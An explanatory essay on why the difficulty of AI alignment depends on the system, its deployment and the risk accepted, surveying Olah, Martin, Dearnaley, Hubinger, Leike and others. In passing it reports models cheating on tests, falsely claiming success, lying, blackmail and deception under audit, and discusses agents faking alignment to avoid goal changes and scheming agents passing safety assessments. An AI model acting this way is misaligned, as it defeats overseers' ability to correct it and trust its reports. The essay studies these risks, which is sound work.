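# How hard is alignment? Why the answer depends on the system, its use and the risk accepted

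## What the question "how hard is alignment?" leaves open

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend, reliably enough for the purpose at hand. It is separate from capability, which is what a system is able to do, so a system can be very capable and pursue the wrong thing, or pursue the right thing and be too weak to achieve it. Researchers have worked on alignment for about 25 years and still disagree about how hard it is. Some expect it to happen more or less by itself, and others think it cannot be done. They disagree partly about AI and partly because the question has no fixed answer until the person asking it says which systems she means, where people will use them and how much remaining risk she would accept.

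Suppose two engineers both say that alignment is hard. One is thinking of the coding agent her company plans to release next year, which will write, run and repair software with little supervision. She worries that it will delete a failing test and report the job as finished. The other is thinking of superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and he doubts that anyone could correct such a system once it was running. Although they give the same answer, they may not agree about any particular system, because neither has said how hard it would be to align the one the other has in mind.

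One person can also hold both opinions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, calls most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned". The rest of the essay explains why he remains very worried about later models, above all those smarter than the people who have to check their work. These opinions are consistent because they concern different systems, so an interviewer who asked him how hard alignment is without naming a system could fairly record either answer.

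The two engineers' situations differ first in capability level, which can be stated by listing tasks a system can do or by comparing it with human experts. The deployment setting also matters, meaning where and how a system runs, what it can access, how many copies there are, who monitors them, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* finds alignment much easier than expected, arguing that people can fail at it many times, still be all right and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. This fairly describes settings where someone notices the failure and survives it. Hubinger is concerned with systems whose failures their overseers may not recognise, so the two are partly describing different situations.

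The question also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. No amount of safety work brings the chance of harm to exactly zero. The residual risk is the probability of some specified harm from misalignment that remains after the safety work, and a person's risk tolerance is the highest residual risk at which she would still call the system aligned enough. Two people can agree on every fact about a system, including that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something disastrous, and still disagree about whether it is aligned enough because their risk tolerances differ.

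### Olah's landmarks

Much of the current vocabulary for alignment difficulty comes from a 2023 thread by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, explaining how people at the company thought about the question. He drew a line with five landmarks, running from trivial through steam engine, Apollo and P vs NP to impossible. Apollo is the American programme that put people on the Moon, and P vs NP is an open problem in theoretical computer science about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Olah then sketched curves above the line to show how different camps spread their probability across the landmarks.

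The curves are the useful part of the chart because they let a person express uncertainty. According to Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), the idea behind the chart is that alignment research raises the chance of a good outcome by dealing with one scenario after another along the difficulty scale, so each advance handles some scenarios that earlier work did not. Hubinger places himself close to the curve that Olah labelled as Anthropic's. He writes that alignment would be in the trivial or steam-engine range if the whole job were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible and sees little evidence against it so far, and he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs NP.

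It is less clear what the line measures. "As hard as the steam engine" could mean that the safety problems resemble those of steam engines, or that solving them would take as much total effort as steam engines did, in whatever form. Readers of the chart have defended both interpretations. The landmark could also describe how well methods carry over to more capable systems. In a comment on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader describes the steam-engine world as one where alignment methods keep working all the way up to superintelligence, progress is slow enough for tests on weaker systems to be informative, and developers do not have to get everything right on the first serious attempt. The commenter adds that anyone who doubts those conditions believes alignment is harder than the steam engine.

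The essayist disagrees. He grants that the amount of work might be modest but still expects that developers could fail, because they would get only one try. Steam engineers could build a bad engine, watch it break and build a better one. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769 had no brakes, since no earlier steam device had needed any, and by one account he drove it into a wall. With superintelligence, the essayist argues, a mistake like forgetting the brakes would kill everyone. So he and his commenter can agree on how much work is involved and still disagree about whether a world in which developers get only one try counts as the steam-engine world. The chart does not settle this, because its single line does not show the number of tries.

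Roger Dearnaley ran into the same problem in early 2026, when he tried to put numbers on the landmarks. He planned to estimate the person-years of work behind each one and the person-years already put into AI safety, then compare how far along the older projects were after the same amount of work. He first had to decide whether "steam engine" meant developing the whole machine or only making it safe. He chose safety alone, partly because steam engines worked fairly well for a long time while still exploding and killing people, so the work on preventing explosions can be separated from the work on power. This choice also spread the landmarks more evenly on a logarithmic scale, which he found convenient.

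With a language model doing much of the arithmetic, he estimated that steam-engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work between about 1700 and 1900. This includes the work of boiler inspectors, designers of safety valves and the physicists who worked out thermodynamics. He could not isolate the safety work for Apollo, because in rocketry it is hard to separate safety from reaching the destination at all. He therefore counted everything from the first rocket equation to the end of the programme, which came to roughly three and a half million person-years. That is more than a hundred times the steam figure, but the comparison is between safety work on one machine and the entire development of another. Counting all of steam engineering would have narrowed the gap, but he does not estimate by how much.

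Mathematicians have put perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P vs NP since Stephen Cook framed the problem 55 years ago. Dearnaley projects a total of 6,000 to 60,000, based on an admittedly arbitrary guess at how much of the work is done. That is about the same as for steam-engine safety and far less than for Apollo, although P vs NP is to the right of Apollo on Olah's line. Dearnaley concludes that past Apollo, a problem's position on the line reflects how much it depends on a new idea that money and staff cannot produce on demand, rather than the quantity of work.

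Dearnaley estimates that alignment has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work so far. The range is wide because the AI models he consulted disagreed and it is unclear who counts as a safety researcher. Steam-engine safety had taken the lower amount by about 1870, with at least three quarters of the work still ahead, and the higher amount by the very end of the century. Dearnaley thinks alignment is not that far along, so he finds the steam-engine comparison a bit too optimistic. Rocketry had taken the same amounts between 1945 and 1954, which he considers an earlier stage than alignment has reached. He guesses that alignment is 10 to 20 per cent done and that the total will fall between the totals for steam-engine safety and rocketry.

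These figures are not very reliable, and he does not claim they are. His choice of where to stop counting is more instructive. He ended the steam total around 1900 because he judged that engines had a reasonable safety record by then. Someone who wanted the record of a modern boiler would have counted well into the twentieth century and reported a harder problem. The Apollo total ends with a programme that, by his own count, lost three of 33 astronauts. Each total depends on a level of risk that somebody found acceptable, and naming the landmark does not tell the reader what that level was.

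### Martin's ten levels

Martin kept Olah's spectrum but dropped the historical comparisons. His scale ranks difficulty by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the overall situation, including the risk from other AI systems. Each technique on the scale builds on the ones before it.

| Level | What would suffice | What that involves |
|---|---|---|
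| 1 | Alignment by default | Ordinary training, without clearly bad goals, already gives systems that pose no significant risk |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People judge a model's outputs across many situations, and training moves the model towards what they prefer |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | An AI model supplies simulated human feedback to cover cases that people miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | AI systems help people supervise work that unaided people cannot check |
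| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Systems aligned by the earlier methods help to invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Overseers use tools that examine a system's internal processes, and penalise signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on potentially catastrophic systems | Researchers study dangerous but contained systems to learn how misalignment arises |
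| 8 | Theoretical research | Researchers understand in advance how a system will generalise, because experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new paradigm | Developers abandon deep learning, the method behind all current leading systems |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment of a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

The table adds an assumption at two points. After level 3, Martin assumes that good behaviour under human judgement no longer shows that a system has the intended goal, since a system aware of its situation may have learned to produce whatever its human judges reward. After level 7, he assumes what the researcher Nate Soares calls a sharp left turn, a sudden gain in generality that makes earlier alignment methods obsolete. Martin presents the order as his own attempt and warns that the steps are uneven. He suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels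 7 and 8.

Martin's scale is more precise than Olah's line. Two people who both answer "level 4" at least agree that human feedback alone will fail and that AI-assisted supervision will be enough. The scale covers only the technical problem, so it leaves out misuse of an aligned system and companies that knowingly train systems on crude goals because competition pushes them to.

The level still depends on the system, however. Martin built the scale for transformative AI but also briefly applies it to existing models. In 2023 he put GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, somewhere between levels 2 and 3, and thought a successor might need level 5. "Level 3" without a named system is therefore incomplete, as "steam engine" was, though less so.

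The same goes for the phrase "well enough" in Martin's definition of alignment difficulty. He defines this difficulty as the complexity and effort required to bring a system's behaviour, objectives and decisions into line with human values and expectations, "well enough" to mitigate the risks from unaligned and potentially dangerous AI. He offers two readings of the phrase. On the first, a technique has to keep working however intelligent the system becomes. On the second, it only has to work for systems powerful enough to reduce the overall risk from AI, for instance by improving cyber defence, exposing misbehaviour in other systems or doing alignment research quickly and safely. Martin calls such systems positively transformative.

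A technique that meets the indefinite reading also meets the other, but the reverse is not true, and much of the optimism in the field depends on that difference. Martin's example is the alignment researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues, who hold that nobody knows an indefinitely scalable solution and that nobody needs one, because it is enough to align a system that can automate alignment research. A critic who insists on indefinite scaling can accept every factual claim Leike makes about present techniques and still rate alignment as much harder, because they disagree about the standard. The critic might also doubt that an aligned research system would solve the rest of the problem, which would be a disagreement about facts. The two kinds of dispute are easy to confuse when both are summarized as "easier than you think" against "harder than you think".

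*How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), a follow-up to the scale, lists more of what a rating depends on: the system's architecture, the difficulty of the tasks it must perform to reduce risk, and the amount and complexity of feedback needed to get it to do those tasks as intended. Constitutional AI might be enough for a plain language model but fail for an equally capable agent trained mainly by trial and error, so a rating has to specify more than the system's capability. Martin defends a single scale against a proposal to plot task difficulty and feedback on two axes, and the disagreement is about capability.

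### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, which helps people structure choices under uncertainty, has a standard check for questions like this. Ronald Howard, one of its founders, asks the analyst to imagine a clairvoyant who knows the future, including every newspaper yet to appear, every instrument reading and any other quantity that could be determined. An event is clearly defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened, and a variable is if the clairvoyant could state its value. In his later teaching, Howard added that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgement, a condition that is important here.

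*Decision Flexibility* (2013) illustrates the limits of a clairvoyant with a bet on coin flips. The clairvoyant can tell you how the next flip will land, but not whether you would do better to bet on horses. He also won't volunteer information, because he answers only unambiguous questions of fact. To learn that your opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air, you would need a psychic, who can answer open-ended questions such as whether anything strange is about to happen.

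Even a clairvoyant could not answer "how hard is alignment?" as it stands. Suppose he knows the internal workings of every AI system, every transcript it will ever produce, the hours each safety team will spend and every harm that will follow. He would still have to ask which system is meant and where it is running, because the same model may behave well in a test environment and badly with access to a company's servers. Once told, he could report how many cases out of a million lead to a certain kind of damage. He would then have to ask whether that number is low enough, because that is a judgement and his knowledge of the facts doesn't settle it.

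A narrower question is "Between January and June, will this coding agent, running with these permissions at this company, delete any customer data that nobody told it to delete?" The clairvoyant can answer this with yes or no. The question is still somewhat vague, for example about what counts as an instruction to delete, and no definition outside mathematics is ever complete. The test only requires that the question be defined well enough for the decision at hand.

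Forecasters use a simpler version. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs an AI model to screen draft questions for a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The model checks for ambiguous definitions, missing years and time zones, and thresholds that fail to distinguish "at least 50 per cent" from "more than 50 per cent". It then scores from 0 to 100 whether ten people who looked at the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome. Ten alignment researchers with the same evidence would not agree on how hard alignment is if half were considering the coding agent and half were trying to extrapolate to superintelligence.

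Martin reaches a similar idea by a different argument in a follow-up. He argues that once one specifies the architecture, the tasks and the environments in which the system will do them, and the combination of training data, feedback and oversight, logical necessity determines whether the system will do the tasks as desired, game the specification or develop a deceptive goal. Howard's clairvoyant could therefore answer the question. But under this formulation success is all or nothing, while a real system may do the task as desired on nearly every occasion and badly on a few, so someone still has to decide how many bad occasions are too many.

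### A formula for the three choices

A little notation helps to keep the choices apart. It is a construction for this purpose and comes from none of the authors above. Let c stand for the capability level of a system, s for the setting in which it runs and e for the safety effort that goes into it. Choose a harm definite enough for the clairvoyant to say whether it occurred, over a stated period, and write

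p(c, s, e)

for the residual risk, the probability that a system of capability c, running in setting s after safety effort e, causes that harm through misalignment. Let r be the risk tolerance. The system is aligned enough when

p(c, s, e) ≤ r.

Aloud, this reads: the chance that misalignment still causes the harm, given how capable the system is, where it runs and how much work went into making it safe, is no greater than the chance we are prepared to accept. Difficulty is then the least effort that makes the statement true:

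D(c, s, r) = the smallest e for which p(c, s, e) ≤ r.

The brackets on the left now contain the tolerance instead of effort, because effort is the quantity being calculated. D has no definite value until c, s and r are specified.

Suppose a system in a particular setting has a residual risk of 8 per cent if nobody does any safety work, and each 1,000 person-years of effort halves that risk. Reaching 1 per cent takes 3,000 person-years, and reaching 0.1 per cent takes about 6,300. Both are correct answers to "how hard is it to align this system?", and they differ only because the tolerance, r, differs.

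The existing scales fit the formula fairly well. Olah's landmarks are values of D, from "trivial", where D is near zero, to "impossible", where no amount of effort brings the risk down to r. Martin's levels replace the quantity e with a ranked list of techniques. If "well enough" means indefinitely, a single technique has to keep p at or below r for every c. On the weaker reading, it has to do so only at the capability where systems become able to reduce overall risk. Dearnaley's closing date of 1900 for the steam engine is implicitly a choice of r. The number of tries, on which the steam-engine essayist and his commenter disagreed, belongs in s because it depends on whether people can detect a failure, survive it and repair the system.

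The notation uses one number each for effort and capability, which leaves out some difficulties. Person-years are not interchangeable, as P vs NP illustrates, and a thousand more researchers on the wrong track might leave p unchanged. Two equally capable architectures may also respond differently to the same training.

The question also leaves open whose probability p is. The clairvoyant doesn't need p, since he already knows whether the harm occurs. The probability is an estimate made by a particular person who doesn't know, so two people who agree on c, s, e and r may still report different values. Surveys about AI are meant to measure this remaining disagreement.

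Estimating D directly is harder than estimating p, because it requires judging what would happen at many levels of effort that nobody will apply. From here on, we therefore hold effort fixed at a stated level, such as the work developers would do if they carried on as they are. With e fixed, the remaining quantities are the residual risk at a given capability in a given setting and the tolerance to compare it with.

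## Which system: difficulty at different levels of capability

A person's risk curve is her estimate of the residual risk at each capability level, with the deployment setting and safety effort held fixed. The two engineers who both said that alignment is hard might have the same curve but be thinking of different points on it, one of next year's coding agent and the other of superintelligence. They might also disagree about the curve's shape. Much of the published argument about alignment difficulty is about whether risk rises steeply, rises gently or falls as systems become more capable.

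### Why risk might rise with capability, and why it might not

The usual reason for expecting alignment to get harder as systems become more capable is that people lose the ability to check the systems' work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger treats supervising a system less smart than its overseer as fairly easy. A person reads the transcript, judges whether the system misbehaved and adjusts the training. Once the system does things too complex for a person to follow, nobody can make that judgement, and there is no reliable basis for adjusting the training. He did not think developers had reached this point by late 2025. People sometimes wanted a model's help to read a transcript, but only because it was long.

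A more capable system also has more ways to act without anyone noticing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, particularly expects trouble when systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things they could do, including hiding their actions, widens sharply at that point (quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, add that as systems become more capable, evaluators have more kinds of misbehaviour to test for, and each kind is harder to find.

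Hubinger also argues that a language model can play many characters, and that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, favours the ones that score well. Suppose there are four: an aligned and a misaligned AI from science fiction, and an aligned and a misaligned AI based on the model's own guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays the last two badly, so training selects against them. A stronger model plays them well, so training starts to select for them, including a misaligned one that is far better at hiding than the one from science fiction. The blackmail that researchers elicited from 2025 models seems to him to be the behaviour of the misaligned science-fiction AI.

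But capability also includes understanding what people want. Researchers once wondered how to convey human values to a system that learned by playing millions of simulated games. Models that start by learning from human text seem to learn a good deal about those values from it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, told Transformer that such models understand human values "fairly innately". If so, a more capable model should misread fewer instructions. However, a model can understand an instruction without being disposed to follow it, so better understanding removes only one source of risk.

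In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, offers some evidence on how the difficulty changes with capability. During the first part of 2025, more reinforcement learning seemed to make models less aligned. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception. Leike wrote a worried internal memo, which he says did not age well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was much more aligned than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. These comparisons come from an automated audit, in which one AI system puts the model into a situation, such as running a shop on the dark web or facing shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, while another judges the result. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

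A risk curve holds effort fixed, but Anthropic changed its training between models, so this decline is not a falling risk curve. Anthropic added training data aimed at particular kinds of misbehaviour and removed a dataset that had made the model more likely to notice when it was being evaluated. We therefore can't infer from the 2025 results how a more capable model trained with the old methods would have behaved. The results do show that fairly simple work was enough for alignment to keep up with capability over that range, at least as far as the audits could detect.

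### McAleese's chart

Stephen McAleese drew the relation between capability and difficulty in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (2023). OpenAI had just announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team hoped to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years by building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then using it to work on the rest of the problem.

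Developers need to align the automated researcher before it can help them with alignment. McAleese thinks they can get around this by bootstrapping, in which they would use existing methods to align a weak assistant, have it suggest better methods, and repeat the process with a stronger one. This only helps if the researcher is easier to align than superintelligence. If the two are equally hard, developers still have to solve a problem as hard as the original, and they have two systems to align instead of one.

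He concluded that most disagreement about the plan stems from how capable a system must be to do useful alignment research, and how difficult it is to align that system compared with a full superintelligence. His chart plots alignment difficulty against capability for systems ranging from GPT-4 to a "sovereign", a superintelligence acting on behalf of all humanity.

In the comments under the post, McAleese came to think that the important thing was how steep the line joining these systems is. On a gentle line, more capable systems follow instructions naturally and few new problems appear. If the line is completely flat, arbitrarily capable systems are no harder to align than current ones. On a steep line, deception and self-preservation emerge quickly as capability grows, and a system may keep learning goals that match the intended ones only in training. He thinks that in this case the only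 way to keep alignment research ahead is to limit progress in capabilities.

The chart plots difficulty, which is closely related to the risk plotted by a risk curve. If a more capable system needs more work to meet the same risk tolerance, then it carries more risk than a less capable one given the same amount of work.

A single rating, such as a position on Martin's ten levels, is what you get by drawing a vertical line at the capability you care about and reading off where the sloping line crosses it. If the sloping line is straight, this can be written

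D = D₀ + k × c*,

where D₀ is the difficulty of aligning today's systems, c* is how far beyond them the required system is, and k is the gradient. In words, the rating is today's difficulty plus the extra difficulty that each step of capability brings, times the number of steps.

Suppose the difficulty of aligning today's systems is 2, in arbitrary units. Ana thinks each step up in capability adds 1 and that the system we need is 6 steps away. Ben thinks each step adds 3 and that the system we need is 2 steps away. Both therefore rate the difficulty of alignment at 8. But for a system 2 steps away, Ana expects a difficulty of 4 and Ben expects 8, and for one 6 steps away, Ana expects 8 and Ben expects 20. An interviewer who recorded only their ratings would miss that they disagree about every system more capable than today's.

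The steps in capability also need defining. In the discussion of his 2025 essay, Hubinger argued that progress is a smooth exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another commenter asked what units he was using, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. The commenter said that, for the same models, an index built from benchmark scores rises roughly linearly over time, while the length of task they can complete rises exponentially. Rescaling the capability axis can therefore change how steeply difficulty rises without changing what anyone expects of a particular system. Comparisons between specified systems don't depend on the scale, so it is better to ask people about those than about how steeply difficulty rises.

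### Whether one axis is enough

In a comment on McAleese's post, Martin wrote that he had pictured his own scale as running along the chart's diagonal, from GPT-4 to the sovereign, but now thought two axes were better. He thought most people who discuss alignment difficulty mean the difficulty of the problem we have to solve, not of the problem in its ultimate form, and that they also disagree about how capable an AI that problem involves. He had combined difficulty and capability in one scale because many people run them together "in a fairly unprincipled way". McAleese replied that the capability axis might be unnecessary if difficulty and capability rise together predictably, but he kept it because nobody knows how steeply difficulty rises.

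A year later Martin had changed his mind. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* starts from what he calls high impact tasks, which would substantially reduce the overall risk from AI if a system did them as intended. In the easier ones, an AI could find better training objectives for other systems or make a computer network secure against attackers quickly and cheaply. In the harder ones, it could synthesise self-replicating nanotechnology or run a large part of the economy and the military through drones and factory robots. The 2024 version of the chart plots the difficulty of these tasks against the complexity of the feedback a system needs to do them properly.

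Martin rejects this version because he thinks people's opinions on the two fall into two camps. One camp expects that developers will need very complex feedback, including tools that inspect a system's internal workings, and that only very difficult tasks will reduce the risk enough. The other expects simpler feedback and easier tasks, such as automated cybersecurity, to be enough. He argues that the opinions go together because the harder you think alignment is, the more you worry about other developers releasing misaligned systems, and the more powerful your own system has to be to protect anyone from them. He grants that the correlation is not exact but still prefers one scale.

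Martin may well be right about the camps, but the chart is about AI systems, not people's beliefs about them. People who expect a hot summer often expect a dry one, but meteorologists still measure temperature and rainfall separately. Martin's explanation also depends on a third belief, that a powerful friendly AI is the way to deal with reckless developers. Someone who thinks governments could restrain those developers can consider alignment extremely hard and see no need for a powerful system.

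One answer could replace the other only if the two were very strongly correlated. Suppose a survey found a correlation of 0.8 between respondents' estimates of the gradient and of the required capability, which would be high for opinions on a subject like this. Each estimate would still leave 36 per cent of the variation in the other unexplained (1 − 0.8² = 0.36).

Leike is one exception to Martin's pattern. He writes that aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that the goal people need to achieve is much easier, because they only need to build a system as good as they are at alignment research. He fits neither camp because he thinks difficulty rises steeply with capability but that people need only a modest level of capability. Someone could also hold the opposite combination, seeing little extra risk in extra capability and assuming that companies will build superintelligence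 because it is profitable.

In a reply to a comment on his 2024 article, Martin says that if automating alignment research counts as a high impact task, a case like Leike's should be rated by the difficulty of aligning the system that does the automating. That seems sensible, but it gives Leike the same low rating as someone who thinks every system will be easy to align. The two would react very differently if the automated researcher arrived late and a company proposed to go ahead with superintelligence regardless. One scale is fine for a quick impression of how worried people are, but a survey meant to find out why they are worried needs both quantities.

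### Today's models and the hard part ahead

Discussions of alignment difficulty often concern one of three kinds of system: current models, a system able to do alignment research, and superintelligence. Hubinger's answer differs among them, and the replies to his 2025 essay show how much each answer depends on which system the reader has in mind.

Hubinger has a good opinion of current models. He would probably rather see the "coherent extrapolated volition" of Claude 3 Opus acted on than that of a median human, though he finds the choice close. The phrase means, roughly, what someone would want if they knew far more and had thought far longer. One commenter answered that the model had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to matching a median human in this respect, because whatever preferences lie behind its pleasant character would probably lead somewhere quite inhuman if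 extrapolated.

Hubinger replied that they would have to specify the extrapolation procedure before the disagreement meant much, and that his essay was warning people not to infer from models' good behaviour now that alignment will be easy in future. The comparison is confusing because it takes a model that people use now and asks what it would want with vastly more ability and knowledge. Someone can think that Claude 3 Opus behaves well in its actual conversations and also that its extrapolated wishes would be terrible. A rating of "current models" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says whether she is rating their present behaviour or their extrapolated wishes.

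His worries about later models come from three ways in which training could go wrong. In a talk at the start of 2024 he had given each a probability of being catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Position in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned system by itself | 5–10% | Cut to 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that people can easily detect |
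| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the most concerning, and hardly encountered yet |

Developers have a strong commercial reason to train systems on jobs such as running a business for months. Training on such jobs rewards gathering money and influence, and doing them well takes an agent with stable long-term goals. Such an agent has a reason to pretend to be aligned, because otherwise its developers would change its goals. Once it pretends successfully, rewarding good results no longer corrects its goals.

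Garriga-Alonso objects to most of this. He argues by induction from today's models, which he considers well aligned. Because each new model is only a little smarter than the last, he says, an aligned model can help to supervise its successor. He cites "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts, assisted by an AI with some expertise, managed to supervise a stronger misaligned model. He also doubts that long tasks will turn models into ruthless optimisers, since models start from human patterns of thought and training would have to push very hard to change that.

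Hubinger agrees that the induction is the main hope and thinks there is a reasonable chance it will work. But he doubts that the gaps will stay small, and he worries that a misaligned model helping to design its successor could align the successor to itself without anyone noticing at the time. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people reviewing model behaviour, and Garriga-Alonso accepted that this should lower his own confidence somewhat. Another reader questioned the sandwiching evidence, arguing that people and current AI systems do well as a team because they are good at different things, and that people would have little to contribute alongside a system that is better than them at everything.

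The experiments support the induction step between systems at or below human level. Nobody has tested it past that level, where several researchers who are optimistic about the present expect the trouble to start. Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, and that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once people can't understand what models do on many tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" when models are "qualitatively very superhuman", as Transformer reports. Hubinger expects the difficulty once systems are smarter than their overseers. These are probably different levels of capability, and "very superhuman" sounds later than the other two. Asking all three about "superhuman AI" would not reveal whether they differed.

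### The system that does alignment research

The middle target comes from a proposal Leike made in 2022. He called it a minimum viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Developers would build one system that is aligned enough, and good enough at research, to help align the next.

In an essay on automating alignment research (2025), Joe Carlsmith writes that he used to think of the difficulty of alignment as the difficulty of getting to an aligned superintelligence with human labour alone, but now considers this "the wrong question". He would first aim for AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build this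 AI. He thinks it is much easier, but admits that this is disputable. The plan depends on this claim, which fails in McAleese's worst case, where the two are equally hard.

Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would be capable of top-level alignment research. If so, there should be a period in which somebody has a system able to do this research, and the open question is whether they can get it to do so safely.

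How capable the system has to be depends on how much help people want from it. Leike told AXRP that automated researchers might do thousands of years' worth of work every week. McAleese checked this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the gain from speeding up part of a task. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

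1 / (1 − f).

Automating half of the research doubles its speed, and automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast. Doing a thousand years of research in a week is a speed-up of about 52,000, which requires automating 99.998 per cent of the work. McAleese thinks it is more realistic for the AI to write papers that would each take a person 100 hours and for a person to spend an hour checking each one, which is a speed-up of 100. The phrase "able to do alignment research" covers both a system that makes researchers twice as fast and one that replaces practically everything they do, but McAleese thinks the second would be much riskier and harder to align.

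Leike argues for the middle target because he thinks people can supervise it. A human-level research system works in its overseers' own field, so they can read and understand what it does. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that companies with this plan have admitted they can't solve the problem themselves, and that they would be relying on a method nobody has ever used for a problem of unknown difficulty. But the essay describes the plan as using "weakly-superhuman" AI, while Leike describes a system about as good as his team. If people's ability to check the work runs out near human level, they could check the system Leike describes but not the one the essay describes. The objection that nobody has done this before applies to both.

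Bowkis and colleagues raise a more specific worry about this target. They assume that the research system has no hidden objective and does not deliberately sabotage the work. In their scenario, each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to assess the safety of the next by estimating the probability that it is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess the following generation. They argue that an assessment could convince everyone involved and still be badly wrong.

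This could happen because alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement goes wrong systematically. Nobody can safely put a powerful agent in a position to do serious damage and watch whether it does. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and have to judge how well the results predict what the agent would do in that position. They also have to combine pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

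A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared assumption matters. Suppose that before any research there is a 50 per cent chance that the next agent is scheming. The agent is then tested in ten papers, once in each. A safe agent always passes, and a scheming agent passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten papers rest on the same assumption about how agents work, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the assumption is wrong, in which case every agent passes every test. If the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming is now about 9 per cent. Passing the tests in a thousand more papers based on the same assumption would leave it at about 9 per cent.

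Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be worse in this respect, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors may not occur to a human reviewer at all. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and saves the test under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. In physics, later experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but in alignment research the correction might come only after somebody has deployed a misaligned system.

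Leike had addressed part of this a few months earlier. He acknowledged that Anthropic had made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards. But he thought researchers could turn many of these into measurable tasks and have models replicate the most interesting results, and that decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of research time. A reader replied that research requires this kind of judgement throughout, even in choosing what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can separate it out and check it. A decision can also matter a great deal without taking much time. Deciding what a year of experiments implies may take an afternoon, and the safety of the next system could depend on it.

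Bowkis and colleagues make a theoretical argument and have no measurements of how often such assessments go wrong. Their evidence from existing models is suggestive. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of cases. They concede that people can catch many of the errors today's models make fairly easily. Carlsmith suggests first automating the research that people can check by experiment, then using the results to improve their ability to check the rest. That might work, but it would have to deal with the problem of shared assumptions.

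The dispute also affects what should count as harm in a question about the middle target. In this scenario, the research system does nothing dangerous itself, but people trust a mistaken assessment and deploy a successor that causes damage. The research system's residual risk could be very low if the question covers only what the system does, but might be much higher if it includes what follows from relying on the system's work. Two respondents could easily interpret the question differently without noticing.

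### How to name a capability level

The most common label for a capability level, "human-level", does not identify one well, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. McAleese noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already knew far more than any researcher and worked much faster, but was not much use for alignment research. By January 2026, according to Leike, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts, and it could run many standard experiments largely by itself. It still lagged in research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Whether Claude was a human-level researcher depends on how much weight you give each of these abilities.

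The alternatives have problems of their own.

| Definition | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "A human-level researcher" | Everyone has some idea of what it means | Abilities are uneven, and people differ from one another |
| Task | "Can write and run a team's experiments" | People can check it for tasks with clear standards | One task may say little about the others |
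| Task length | "Completes half of the tasks that take an expert a day" | Gives a number that works across models | Tests run out at long durations |
| Named model | "Claude Opus 4.5" | Leaves little doubt which system is meant | Cannot describe systems that don't exist yet |

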